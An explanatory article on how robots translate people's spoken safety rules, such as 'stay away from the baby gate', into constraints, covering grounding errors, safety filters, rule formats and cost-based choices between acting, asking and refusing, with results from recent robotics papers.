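# Human confirmation and language correction of robot safety constraints

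## What happens between a spoken safety rule and a robot's motion

A safety constraint is a limit on where a robot may go or how it may move. Manufacturers build in some limits, such as not hitting walls or exceeding a set speed. Several robotics groups now let the people around a robot add their own limits in ordinary speech, which software translates into constraints that the robot's controller can enforce. The software can mistranslate what a person says. Human confirmation is the person's check on the translation, and language correction is a spoken change to a rule that came out wrong or no longer fits.

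Many rules people care about are semantic constraints, which depend on what things are or mean to somebody and not only on their shape. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expensive rug. A robot that maps a home by geometry alone treats the rug as open floor, and a more detailed map would not show that the owner wants no wheels on it.

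Designers turn to users because a programmer could not have known about the rug, a floor mat that matters only while someone exercises on it, or a warehouse aisle taped off for the day. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) gives the example of a nurse who wants a delivery robot to be quiet around one patient's bed. Older safety controllers had no way to accept such rules. *AnySafe* (2025), which lets users specify constraints at run time with pictures of undesirable states, describes most existing methods as assuming a constraint fixed in advance.

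### From six words to a patch of floor

Suppose a family has a mobile robot that carries laundry around the ground floor, where there are baby gates at the foot of the stairs and across the kitchen doorway. The toddler likes to push an arm through the bars of the stair gate, so a parent tells the robot, "Stay away from the baby gate." The robot's map already shows the gate as a solid object, so the robot would not have hit it. But it might have passed a few centimetres from the bars, and the parent wants it to stay farther away.

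The parent's words are the first of four stages. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, then converts them into a constraint record, a short structured form of the rule. For the gate it might look like this:

```
type:         keep out
object:       baby gate
distance:     0.5 m
speed limit:  none
scope:        always, every task
```

Only the top two lines come from what the parent said. The software added the half metre and the word "always". Scope here means the objects, places, times, tasks and people a rule applies to, and it is easy to leave out. For example, the template that Feng and colleagues use has entries for the type of rule, the object, the distance and the limits on speed and turning, but none for the times or tasks the person meant the rule to cover.

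The record still lacks the gate's location. Grounding, the third stage, links the words "baby gate" to a particular object or region that the robot perceives. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text as input, usually makes this link. The term covers both detectors that find an object from a free description and larger models that can generate text about a whole scene. Here the VLM marks the pixels in the camera image that match the phrase. Because the camera also measures depth, the software can calculate where those pixels lie in the room, project them onto the floor plan and add the half-metre margin to produce a patch of floor around the gate.

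At the fourth stage the robot moves, and its controller keeps it off the patch.

### What the safety filter does

Two pieces of software share control of the robot at that last stage. The nominal policy is the ordinary planner or learned controller that directs the robot in doing the laundry, and it may not include the gate rule. The safety filter sits between the nominal policy and the wheels. It overrides commands that would break a constraint and lets the rest through. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics, divides a filter into a monitor that evaluates each proposed command, a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe, and a scheme for intervening.

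The monitor checks against the failure set, which is the set of robot states that the constraints forbid. A state is the robot's position and heading, and often its speed. For the gate rule, the failure set contains every state in which the robot is on the patch. For a rule like "go slowly near the sofa", it would contain the states in which the robot is near the sofa and moving too fast.

Staying out of the failure set takes some foresight, because a robot cannot stop at once. Feng and colleagues gave their simulated robot a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and a braking limit of 3 metres per second squared, which works out to a stopping distance of 0.375 metres. A robot that heads straight for the gate at top speed, 0.3 metres from the edge of the patch, has broken no rule yet but can no longer brake in time. The filter therefore works with a safe set *S*, which leaves out such states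 as well as the failure set itself. In its simplest form the filter is

$$
u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{nominal}} & \text{if } s \in S \\ u_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

where *s* is the robot's current state, *u* the command that reaches the wheels, *u*<sub>nominal</sub> the command from the nominal policy and *u*<sub>safe</sub> the one from the fallback policy. While the robot crosses the living room the filter changes nothing. As it nears the gate the filter takes over and brakes or steers away.

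A hard switch of this kind can make the robot jerk back and forth at the boundary, so other filters choose the permitted command closest to the nominal policy's. Methods for finding *S* also vary. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the failure set to find all the states from which the robot can no longer avoid it. Control barrier functions limit how fast the robot may approach the edge of *S*. The choice between them hardly matters for a person's rule, since both start from a failure set supplied by someone or something else.

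Some designs combine the stages. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) feed the language constraint directly into a learned filter. They report fewer violations but only partial transfer to constraints absent from the filter's training. Such a design also leaves a person less to inspect. A separate record and patch of floor are useful partly because someone can look at them.

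### Rules the robot proposes

The parent stated the gate rule, but a robot can also infer a rule from the scene and propose it, which helps with dangers that nobody thought to mention. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot drags the pitcher off the table without its arm ever touching it. Few people would think to state a rule about that in advance.

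*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that works entirely from inferred rules. A VLM uses camera images to describe which regions are safe and which are unsafe, such as the area around a wet-floor sign. CORE then enforces these rules without asking a person to confirm them. Half of the 60 simulated runs through a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area steered the robot towards a violation, such as crossing a line of traffic cones. CORE prevented 93.3% of those violations, compared with 16.6% for a version that wrote its rules before it had observed the site.

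A VLM can pick up a good deal from a scene, but it also tends to propose too many rules. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model infer common-sense rules for a robot arm, such as not carrying a cup of water above a laptop, and compared its output with a list of more than 50 correct constraints. With the better of two prompting methods, the model found 99% of the rules on the list, but only 60% of the rules it produced belonged there. A home robot with that record would rarely miss a hazard but would often restrict itself for no reason.

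Stated and inferred rules need different checks. A parent who has said "stay away from the baby gate" can compare the robot's record of the rule with those words. If the robot notices the gate by itself and proposes to stay out of the hallway whenever the toddler is around, the parent has no instruction to compare the rule with and has to decide whether the family wants it at all. People still need to state some rules, because a robot can't tell from a picture of a rug that its owner cares about it.

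### Four ways the gate rule can come out wrong

A *wrong rule* is a misreading of the words. For example, the language model might classify the parent's sentence as a speed limit and record it as "move slowly near the baby gate". The robot then obeys the recorded rule by moving slowly past the gate, at arm's length from the toddler.

In a *wrong object* error, the robot records the rule correctly but grounds it in the wrong object. For example, the robot hears a rule about the stair gate while facing the kitchen, and the VLM marks the kitchen gate instead. The robot still treats the stair gate as open floor with a thin obstacle. A fireguard with similar bars could cause the same mistake.

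*Wrong extent* means that the system identifies the right gate but forbids a region of the wrong size. The robot can come within reach of the child if the region covers only the bars, and can no longer get to the laundry basket if it fills the hallway. The person's wording can make the region too small or too large. In a simulated home gym, Santos and colleagues found that the forbidden area their system inferred was 0.83 times the true area when the command named the "floormat and weights" and 4.04 times when it named the "exercise station". Even a ratio near 1 would not show that the region was in the right place, because the ratio measures only size. The inferred and true regions overlapped fairly little in both simulated homes, though the team found that this did little harm to the robot's behaviour, which depends mostly on what lies nearby.

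Finally, a robot can apply a rule at the wrong time, in the wrong place or to the wrong task, which is *wrong scope*. For example, the parent meant the rule for the daytime, but the robot refuses to collect a basket beside the gate at night, when the toddler is asleep. Or the robot treats the rule as part of the laundry task and stops following it when it starts to vacuum. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that keeps applying a once-correct rule using stale evidence, as would happen if the family moved the gate to the upstairs landing and the patch stayed at the foot of the stairs. Matching rules to scenes by resemblance does not solve this. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) notes that a rule can be semantically similar to what the robot sees and still not be one it should enforce there. A robot that relies on resemblance could, for instance, wrongly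 apply the gate rule to a folded baby gate in a cupboard.

These errors can overlap. A box that covers both the gate and the door beside it could count as wrong object or wrong extent. The distinction is still useful because the errors show up in different places and at different times. A misread word shows up in the record and a misplaced region shows up on a map, but a wrong scope might not show up until the next week.

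### Why the filter cannot catch these errors

Santos and colleagues distinguish the failure set "in the human's mind" from the one the robot has inferred. The filter receives only the inferred set. Roughly, it guarantees that if the robot starts inside the safe set and the model of its motion is accurate, the robot will never enter the inferred failure set. The guarantee does not cover any floor that the parent meant to forbid but the software failed to mark.

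Suppose two families have identical hallways and give the same command, but one means the stair gate and the other means the kitchen gate. The software marks the stair gate in both homes. The filter receives the same map, the same patch and the same commands from the nominal policy, so it produces the same motion, which is right in one home and wrong in the other. The filter could not distinguish the two cases even with better mathematics.

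Experiments show that such a failure can go undetected. In the simulated gym, Santos and colleagues also ran a filter that included the physical obstacles but not the spoken rule. The robot drove through the forbidden workout area, and the filter intervened for 0.0% of the trip. Brunke and colleagues report no violations in the 40 trajectories they ran with their full filter, but they counted violations against the filter's own constraints, including those the language model had generated. Their result shows that the filter enforced its constraints, but not whether those constraints were right.

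CORE's failures show a similar pattern. Ravichandran and colleagues ran 30 trials on a real four-legged robot, and CORE succeeded in 26. One failure came from an overly cautious rule, and the others came from misplaced constraints or misidentified objects. The researchers traced no failures to enforcement, either in these trials or in simulation. These are small numbers from one laboratory, and enforcement also has limits. In one of the gym tests, the filter needed about three seconds to incorporate a new rule, and a command that came too late left the robot unable to avoid the area completely. Still, most problems seem to arise before the filter has a rule to enforce. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, accordingly lists valid constraints among the conditions for a separate safety checker to be effective.

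An oversized forbidden region is usually noticeable because the robot stalls. When Feng and colleagues tested an earlier detector that marks objects with loose boxes, the robot ran out of time in 45% of the exclusion-zone runs because the oversized region blocked its path. A family would notice a robot stuck in the hallway. But if the region is too small or surrounds the wrong gate, the robot does its chores smoothly, and the family may not discover the error until the toddler reaches through the bars.

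A second language model could catch some of these errors by comparing the record with the sentence. For example, it could flag a speed limit where the parent had asked for distance. But it could not work out which of two gates the parent meant, or whether the rule applies at night, if neither the sentence nor the image contains the answer. The parent knows, so designers ask the parent to check the record. Whether this check works depends on what the parent is shown. A record that reads "keep out, baby gate, 0.5 m" could describe either gate, so a parent who sees only those words may approve a rule for the wrong one.

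## Stating a rule and turning it into an enforceable constraint

The parent can check only what the software produces while turning the sentence into a patch of floor, and research groups have designed this intermediate step in quite different ways. Santos and colleagues' system maps the words almost directly to an area of floor, while Feng and colleagues have a language model write the rule down first. Both systems would accept the gate rule, but they leave different parts of it to guesswork.

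### From a detector's box to a new safe set

In the system that Santos and colleagues built, the person's sentence goes to OWLv2, a VLM that draws a box around each matching object in the camera image. The software projects the boxed pixels onto the floor but ignores those beyond a set distance from the robot, since a box around a faraway object also takes in a good deal of open floor. The result joins the failure set:

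$$
\hat{F}_{t+1} = \hat{F}_t \cup \text{proj}(B_t)
$$

Here *F̂*<sub>t</sub> is the failure set the robot has inferred by time *t*, *B*<sub>t</sub> is the set of boxes, and proj is the projection onto the floor. At the start, *F̂* contains only the obstacles on the robot's map. Because the update takes a union, the set can grow but never shrink, so the update cannot revoke a rule.

A larger failure set makes the old safe set wrong, and the software has to recompute it while the robot drives. Santos and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which gives every state *s* a value *V*(*s*). Roughly, the value is the narrowest margin the robot would have from the failure set if it steered as well as possible against the worst disturbance, such as a slipping wheel. A negative value means that the robot can no longer stay out. The safe set is therefore

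$$
S = \{\, s : V(s) \ge 0 \,\}
$$

Computing *V* from scratch for every position and heading is slow, so the team starts each new calculation from the previous solution, a technique called warm starting. A new patch at the foot of the stairs changes the values around the stairs but hardly any in the kitchen, so most of the old solution still holds and the calculation converges sooner.

Even so, the three-second update in the home gym left little time for a late command. The robot received "Avoid the floor mat and weights" at 6, 9 or 12 seconds into its drive. The command at 12 seconds came too late, and the filter could only steer the robot out of the zone as fast as possible. A planner that had the rule but no safety filter already failed at nine seconds, because it slowed down but could not turn sharply enough. The simulated robot had a top speed of one metre per second, so it could cover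 three metres during the update. In a family's hallway that may be the whole distance to the gate, so a parent who speaks up when the robot is already rolling towards the toddler needs a stop command rather than a new rule.

The filter also adds some travel time when it works. A real wheeled robot took about 18 seconds to complete a trip with a planner that ignored a strip of caution tape, and about 26 seconds with the full system, which respected the tape.

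Wording also matters, at least for some objects. The inferred areas of 0.83 and 4.04 times the true one came from the same room and the same command, "Avoid the …", completed with different phrases. The detector marked more of the room as the phrases became vaguer. In the hallway scene, though, "carpet", "rug", "expensive rug" and "rug in the hallway" all gave areas close to the true size, probably because a rug has an edge that a camera can see and an "exercise station" doesn't. Eight phrases in two simulated homes are limited evidence, but they suggest that the parent does better to name the gate than to say "the area by the stairs".

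This design also has no entry for distance, so it would turn "stay away from the baby gate" and "don't drive over the baby gate" into nearly the same rule. A rug doesn't need a distance, because the owner only wants the wheels off the rug itself. But the box around the gate would project onto the strip of floor that the gate already occupies, and perhaps onto a bit of staircase visible between the bars. Only the small margin that the team added to allow for delays would keep the robot away from the gate, so it could still pass a few centimetres from the toddler's hand.

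### Filling in a template

Feng and colleagues give GPT-4o the person's sentence, a blank template, a description of what the robot can do and a few worked examples, and the model returns the completed template. The template has a separate entry, called the buffer, for the distance to keep from the object. Sentences such as "avoid the swimming pool" or "slow down on the carpet" fit the template easily. Others, such as the test sentence "Fruits can fall from the trees", only express a worry, and the model has to decide what the person wants the robot to do about it.

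The system then uses two image models to find the object. The first finds the region that matches the person's words but blurs its outline, so a second model draws sharp outlines, without identifying which object the person named. The system keeps the sharp outlines that overlap sufficiently with the matched region, which leaves out much of the surrounding floor that a detector's bounding box would include. It also adds each new view to a three-dimensional model of the object, so the patch around the gate stays on the map after the robot turns away.

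For a keep-out rule, the failure set is

$$
F = \{\, x : d(x) - b \le 0 \,\}
$$

where *d*(*x*) is the distance from the robot in state *x* to the object and *b* is the buffer. "Be extra careful near the stairs" needs a condition on speed as well. In essence, the software takes the larger of two margins, one for distance and one for speed:

$$
\max\big(d(x) - b,\; v_{\max} - v\big) \le 0
$$

The larger margin falls to zero only when the robot is both too close to the stairs and too fast, so the robot is allowed to pass the stairs slowly or drive quickly elsewhere.

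Feng and colleagues tried six types of rule in simulation, with five runs for each rule. A run succeeded if the robot kept the rule, hit nothing and reached its goal within 35 seconds.

| Type of rule | Example | Runs | Kept the rule | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion zone | avoid rugs | 20 | 100% | at most 90% |
| Spatial relation | avoid going beneath the table | 25 | 100% | 92% |
| Buffer | stay away from chairs | 10 | 100% | 80% |
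| Pace | move slowly near the sofa | 30 | 93% | 90% |
| Two rules at once | avoid the table, move slowly on the carpet | 15 | 93% | 73% |
| Intent | be extra careful near stairs | 10 | 100% | 60% |

The exclusion-zone figure is an upper limit because the robot ran out of time in 10% of those runs. Stalling was also the most common failure in most of the other rows. With the vague "intent" rules, the robot broke no rule but never arrived in 40% of runs.

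The 100% scores are not equally strong evidence. A comparison filter without the spoken rules still satisfied the "beneath" rules in 80% of runs, presumably because the robot's route seldom led under anything. It satisfied the buffer rules in none of its runs, so those are a much better test. The buffer rules are also the closest match to the gate rule, but there were only ten runs, and the simulated robot had exact position data and noise-free sensors. The hardware experiment tested one rule, about a standing desk in a cluttered office.

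The team tested the language model separately by giving it 12 instructions five times each. It produced a correct record in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight. Asking when unsure and never producing an incorrect record would be close to ideal, but this sample is too small to show that such errors never occur. If the 60 attempts were independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5% at the 95% confidence level. Because they were repeats of only 12 sentences, counting each sentence once raises that limit to about 22%.

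GPT-4o dates from 2024, and several generations of models have followed it. A newer model would probably misread fewer sentences, but it would still have to supply a distance that the parent never mentioned.

### How an unstated distance can close a hallway

The effect of that distance is easy to calculate. If the gate is a straight line of width *w*, the floor within a distance *b* of it consists of a rectangle on each side and a half circle at each end:

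$$
A = 2wb + \pi b^2
$$

Overestimating the buffer distance can enlarge the forbidden area more than overestimating the object's size. For a gate 0.9 metres wide, a buffer of 0.5 metres gives a forbidden area of about 1.7 square metres, and a buffer of 1.0 metre gives about 4.9. If the detector instead measured the gate at twice its real width and the buffer stayed at 0.5 metres, the area would grow by only 0.9 square metres.

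About half of the patch lies behind the stair gate, where the robot can't go anyway. The other half reaches into the hallway. Suppose the hallway is 1.2 metres wide and the stairs open off one side. The robot in Feng and colleagues' simulation had a radius of 0.25 metres, so it needs a gap of 0.5 metres. A buffer of 0.5 metres leaves 0.7 metres, which is enough for the robot to pass. A buffer of 1.0 metre leaves 0.2 metres, so the robot can't get through to move the laundry. Any buffer above 0.7 metres blocks the hallway, and a language model can't tell from "stay away from the baby gate" whether the buffer should be larger or smaller than that.

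People can agree on a buffer distance and still misunderstand how much clearance it gives. A setting of 0.5 metres leaves half a metre of clear floor next to the gate if the software measures from the robot's edge, but lets the robot's side come within 0.25 metres of the bars if it measures from the robot's centre. The constraint record would look the same in both cases.

The buffer tests illustrate this problem. One of the two instructions specified a margin of 0.25 metres from cars. The other, "Stay away from chairs", gave no distance, so a person or the system had to choose one. A perfect score on that rule shows that the robot kept the chosen distance, but the person who wanted the rule might have chosen a different one.

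Rules that are harmless individually can also block the robot when combined. If the parent later asks the robot to stay 0.3 metres from a shoe rack opposite the gate, only 0.4 metres of the hallway is left and the robot has no route. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of research on robot manipulation, calls this over-constraint. In the opposite problem, under-constraint, a plan satisfies the written rule but violates what the person meant. This would happen if the software set the gate's buffer to five centimetres. The review recommends turning such rules into explicit objects that people can inspect, though how much they can inspect depends on the form the rule takes.

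### What a person could inspect in each form of rule

Researchers have used at least four forms, and the gate rule looks very different in each.

| Form | The gate rule in that form | What the form leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Template record | keep out, baby gate, 0.5 m | which gate, and when the rule applies |
| Temporal-logic formula | always not near(baby_gate) | how close "near" is |
| Generated code | a function that returns True for forbidden points | which object stands at those coordinates |
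| Controller settings | a preset named "critical" | everything specific to the gate |

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added symbols for time, such as **G** for "always" and **U** for "until". A formula can therefore hold the scope that Feng and colleagues' template has no room for. If the parent meant the rule only for the hours when the toddler is up, the formula could be

$$
\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{toddler awake} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{near}(\text{gate})\big)
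$$

*T3 Planner* (2025) uses a related logic for rules about regions, deadlines and the order of subtasks.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that checking a translation is worthwhile. In its system, GPT-4 translates each English rule into a formula, and software compiles the formulas into a chart of permitted sequences of events. The system checks each step against the chart before the robot acts. If a step is forbidden, the system blocks it and sends an explanation to the robot's language-model planner so that the planner can try something else.

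Two sets of simulated household tests used up to five rules per task. With the rules only in its instructions, the planner stayed safe in 56% of runs in both sets. Using unverified formulas to block steps raised this to 84% and 94%. Once experts had verified the formulas, the planner stayed safe in every run. The share of completed tasks also rose, from 76% and 88% to 98%, because mistranslated rules no longer stopped the robot from doing harmless things.

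The experiment favors the check in two ways. The experts specialized in temporal logic and had written the English sentences themselves, so they knew exactly what each formula should mean. The scoring also used the formulas themselves, so a system that enforces them properly should score 100%. The gap between unchecked and checked formulas is still informative because it comes from translation errors, but it is little evidence of how well the check would work for a parent, who may not be able to read a formula at all.

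A plain-English version of a rule can differ from the formula beside it. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, gives one of its rules in both forms. The English version requires that a jar stay on the table until its lid is closed. The formula also requires that the robot never drop the jar and always keep it upright. Those added conditions are sensible, but a person who approved the English sentence would not have seen them.

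Formulas also hide geometry. In the gate formula, somebody must already have defined "near". Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Do That!*, raise this objection to logic-based systems and have a language model write a short Python function instead. The function takes a point in the room and returns True if the robot may not go there. For the gate it might be:

```
def is_in_constraints_gate(x, y, z):
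    dx = max(abs(x - 2.0) - 0.45, 0)
    dy = abs(y - 3.1)
    return dx**2 + dy**2 < 0.5**2
```

Anyone who reads Python can see the region's exact shape, including the half metre in the last line, but the code doesn't show whether the stair gate or the kitchen gate stands at (2.0, 3.1).

The STPR system fills the forbidden region with 1,000 sample points, treats them as imaginary obstacles and lets a standard route planner find a way around. It handled a security camera's field of view, a hidden hole, an animal in the kitchen and a hot fireplace, each correctly in all ten simulated runs. A response took 12 to 18 seconds, nearly all of it waiting for the language model. That is too slow for a parent who wants to stop a moving robot, but fast enough for a rule given in advance.

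The commands in these tests were far more complete than "stay away from the baby gate". For the fireplace, the prompt gave the coordinates, the heat intensity, how quickly the heat falls off, the highest acceptable intensity and a safety distance of half a metre. The experiment tested whether a model can turn a fully specified rule into code, not whether it can fill in missing details.

Seffo and colleagues' tests of six language models offer some evidence on how much the choice of model matters. The smallest model failed in every scenario, a mid-sized one trained on code worked after small changes to the prompt, and the larger ones always worked. They noticed that a model succeeded either every time or never. If that holds for household rules, repeating the same sentence to a robot that misinterpreted it wouldn't help much.

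A reader can inspect and approve the function's code without any warning that a later step will fail. When the team cut the number of sample points from 1,000 to 100, the planner returned a route through the camera's field of view, presumably because the imaginary obstacles were too sparse to block it.

*Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model much less freedom over safety. For a robot arm that works beside a person, the model picks one of three controller modes, which stop the arm before any contact, allow contact at low speed, or keep contact forces low. It also picks a group of settings with a name that a user could easily understand, such as "critical" for risky situations or "beginner" for an inexperienced user. The researchers fixed the options beforehand, so a misreading can result in the wrong choice but not in a speed limit that nobody has examined.

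In a study with 18 people, 83% agreed that the system took their preferences into account, and 94% preferred it to an earlier method. The study covered preferences, such as how the arm should hand over a screwdriver, but not prohibitions. Presets are the easiest form to read, but users can express the least about a rule with them. None of the presets refers to a place, for example, so a parent could use them to make the robot gentler everywhere but not to protect one gate.

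### Menus and sketches

A designer can also reduce gaps in a rule by changing how the person states it. In *Let's Keep It Safe*, Mandel, Best and colleagues (2019) tested a rule builder for software rather than robots. Paid online workers used it to decide when an educational game could safely show a given hint to a child. They chose from drop-down menus to build a sentence such as "the action applies to a state if …", and a button showed them one situation that their rule allowed and one that it excluded.

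For about the same total pay, one group wrote rules with the menus and another judged situations one at a time. The rules marked 1,246 situations as safe, while the individual judgements marked 269. One of the researchers checked a sample and found that 41% of the situations allowed by the rules were safe, compared with 24% of those that workers had approved individually. The rules were more accurate and cheaper per situation, but most of the sampled situations they allowed were still unsafe.

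Parents would probably do better than the workers, who had to judge what suits a stranger's maths exercise, because parents know what they want for their own hallway. A menu would expose missing choices here too, since a parent couldn't submit "Keep [distance] from [which gate] during [when]" with the brackets empty. The counterpart of the example button would be a map that shows one spot where the robot may still drive and one where it may not.

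Drawing may work better than words for showing the extent of a region. *AnyUser* (2026) describes a system that takes instructions as sketches, with optional words. The study's 32 participants included older adults, people who do not speak and people with little experience of technology. An expert rated how well the robot's movements matched the sketches, and the group averages ranged from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 5. The study tested tasks such as wiping an area, not forbidden zones, but a parent could similarly draw a line across the hallway floor to set the buffer without having to think of a number.

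### Whose sentences the experiments used

Almost every result so far rests on sentences that researchers wrote. Santos and colleagues filled in the templates "Avoid the X" and "Don't drive over the X". Feng and colleagues used short commands that mostly name one object and one restriction, the experts in Yang and colleagues' study composed their own rules, and the STPR prompts included coordinates. The tests show what the software does with such sentences, but not whether a parent would say them, so the success rates may not hold for a family's own words.

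The closest evidence on ordinary wording concerns tasks, not safety rules. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed 50 people videos of 15 manipulation tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person, collecting 750 instructions. For single-step tasks, people expressed 95% of the actions, objects and destinations, and named 89% outright. For tasks with three or more steps, they expressed 74% and named only 27% outright, leaving the listener to work out the rest from the scene. Instructions for these longer tasks were about 16 words long, up from 9 for single-step tasks.

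If people word safety rules in a similar way, the plain gate rule should cause little trouble, since it has one object and one restriction. A rule with conditions may cause more. For example, a parent may want the robot to keep half a metre from the stair gate while the toddler is up, pass freely at night and ignore the kitchen gate, but could easily say only "be careful round the stairs when she's about". That sentence omits the distance and the kitchen gate, and it belongs to the "intent" type, which had the lowest success rate in Feng and colleagues' tests.

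Xu and Wu also measured how different omissions affect a robot's performance. With a fully explicit instruction, the best of the three robot control models they tested completed 38% of its simulated tasks. Using a description that the robot had to resolve from the scene, such as "the bin on the left", lowered the completion rate by 2.8 percentage points, and leaving the reference out lowered it by 11.1. These results suggest that "the gate by the stairs" is fairly safe to use in a command, but "keep away from there" is not. Neither Santos and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested a command like the second one.

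## Deciding when the robot should ask a question

A robot that hears "keep away from there" can act on its best guess, ask what "there" means, or refuse. Feng and colleagues' language model asked for clarification in eight of its 60 attempts, but a designer who wants to control how often that happens needs a rule for choosing. One such rule is to estimate the expected loss from each option and choose the option with the lowest.

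### Comparing the costs of acting, asking and refusing

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies this rule to robots that take instructions through a language model. An instruction is clear if it has one sensible reading, which the robot can and may carry out. It is ambiguous if it has several readings that lead to different actions, and infeasible if it needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks. An unsafe instruction breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without the authority to give it. Each choice then has a cost that depends on which kind of instruction it was:

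| Choice | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are preferences, not measurements. Carrying out an unsafe instruction counts as 20 times as bad as asking a needless question. Asking about an unsafe instruction still has a penalty of 2, because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out anyway.

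The robot doesn't know which column it is in, so it works with probabilities. The expected cost of a choice *a* is

$$
R(a) = \sum_{c} p_c \, \lambda(a, c)
$$

where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the probability of condition *c* and *λ*(*a*, *c*) is the entry in the table.

Suppose the gate rule is already in force and the parent says, "Fetch the laundry basket from the hallway." There is probably one basket with a free route to it. But there might be two baskets, which would make the instruction ambiguous, or the basket might stand inside the forbidden patch by the gate, which would make it unsafe. With probabilities of 0.80 for clear, 0.15 for ambiguous and 0.05 for unsafe, the costs are

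$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{execute:} \quad & 0.15 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 20 = 1.75 \\
\text{ask:} \quad & 0.80 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.90 \\
\text{refuse:} \quad & 0.80 \times 4 + 0.15 \times 3 = 3.65
\end{aligned}
$$

so the robot asks. More than half the cost of acting comes from the 5% chance that the basket is too close to the gate.

If a better camera view changes the probabilities to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the expected loss is 0.40 for executing, 0.97 for asking and 3.92 for refusing, so the robot fetches the basket without asking a question.

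In general, this table tells the robot to act only if

$$
p_{\text{clear}} > 5\,p_{\text{ambiguous}} + 2\,p_{\text{infeasible}} + 18\,p_{\text{unsafe}}
$$

If the only doubt is about which basket the parent means, the robot needs to be more than 83% sure that the instruction is clear to act without asking. If the only doubt is about danger, it needs to be almost 95% sure that the action is safe, and it refuses once the probability of danger passes 60%. A family that finds questions a nuisance could double the numbers in the "ask" row, which would lower the 83% threshold to 71%.

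The table fits errands better than new safety rules. A robot that refuses to fetch a basket stays where it is, but one that refuses "stay away from the baby gate", perhaps because it can't find the gate, will keep driving past the gate unless it also stops. Refusing a safety rule therefore carries risk, and the robot should at least tell the parent that it isn't enforcing the rule.

The penalty of 5 for acting on an ambiguous instruction also looks too low for a rule. A robot that misreads an errand brings the wrong basket once, but if it misreads a rule and protects the wrong gate, it may drive past the right gate for weeks. If the parent also set that penalty to 20, the penalty in the second example would be 1.00 for acting and still 0.97 for asking, so the robot would ask after all.

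### What happens when the probabilities are wrong

These calculations assume that the probabilities are calibrated, which means that about 95% of the instructions rated 95% likely to be clear really are clear. Suppose the software assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 to a batch of instructions for which the true proportions are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The robot calculates an expected cost of 0.40 and acts each time without asking. The actual average cost is 1.75, nearly twice the cost of asking, so the robot should have asked.

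One way to get usable probabilities from a language model is to have it classify the same instruction ten times and count the votes. In Derner's calibration data, all ten votes agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model, so the count could seldom distinguish slight uncertainty from none. CATWAY therefore also has the model rate the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A logistic regression, fitted to 432 labelled household instructions, converts the votes and ratings into probabilities. Each decision requires eleven answers from the model.

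Derner tested CATWAY on another 441 household instructions with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The average cost per instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.83 for a simple prompt that told the model to answer "execute", "ask" or "refuse", and 0.57 when the prompt also included the cost table. But CATWAY was more cautious, carrying out 72% of the clear instructions compared with 92% for the simple prompt.

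The method depends heavily on calibration. With two of the six model set-ups, a version that used only the votes asked about every instruction with ten out of ten votes for "clear", and it never carried out a clear instruction. Including the ratings fixed this. Derner suggests that an operator could watch for the same problem by tracking how often people answer a question by confirming the instruction unchanged, though nobody has tested that beyond these experiments.

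CATWAY also carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the models, but this is weak evidence that the cost calculation helps, because the simple prompt carried out only one unsafe instruction in 852 decisions. Nearly all of the reduction in cost came from avoiding other mistakes. The tests used only text, so no robot moved, and a script supplied the person's replies.

When Derner applied the fitted method unchanged to a factory cell, a delivery robot and a smart-home benchmark, a simpler rule did about as well. Under that rule, the system kept every reading of the instruction that passed a confidence threshold and asked a question if more than one remained.

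### Asking when several readings survive

That simpler rule adapts KnowNo, which *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced. In KnowNo, a language model scores several possible next actions, and the software discards those that score below a threshold. If only one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help. For example, a robot that has to put a bowl in the microwave should ask which bowl, since the wrong one could start a fire. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses labelled examples to set the threshold so that the remaining actions include a correct one at a chosen rate.

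For the gate rule, the stair gate might score 0.55, the kitchen gate 0.40 and the fireguard 0.05. Only the two gates score above a threshold of 0.20, so the threshold determines both that the robot should ask and what it should ask about. But it doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake. Two laundry baskets with the same scores as the gates would trigger the same question, even though fetching the wrong basket hardly matters.

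KnowNo also assumes that the robot can perform whichever action it selects. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. The robot arm's controller proposes ten movements, a learned model predicts the result of each, and a VLM describes the results in words. The VLM then scores each description against the instruction, along with an extra option, "none of the above". If only one movement passes the threshold, the arm carries it out. If several options pass, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, a question wouldn't help, so the robot asks a person to take over the controls and later learns from the correction.

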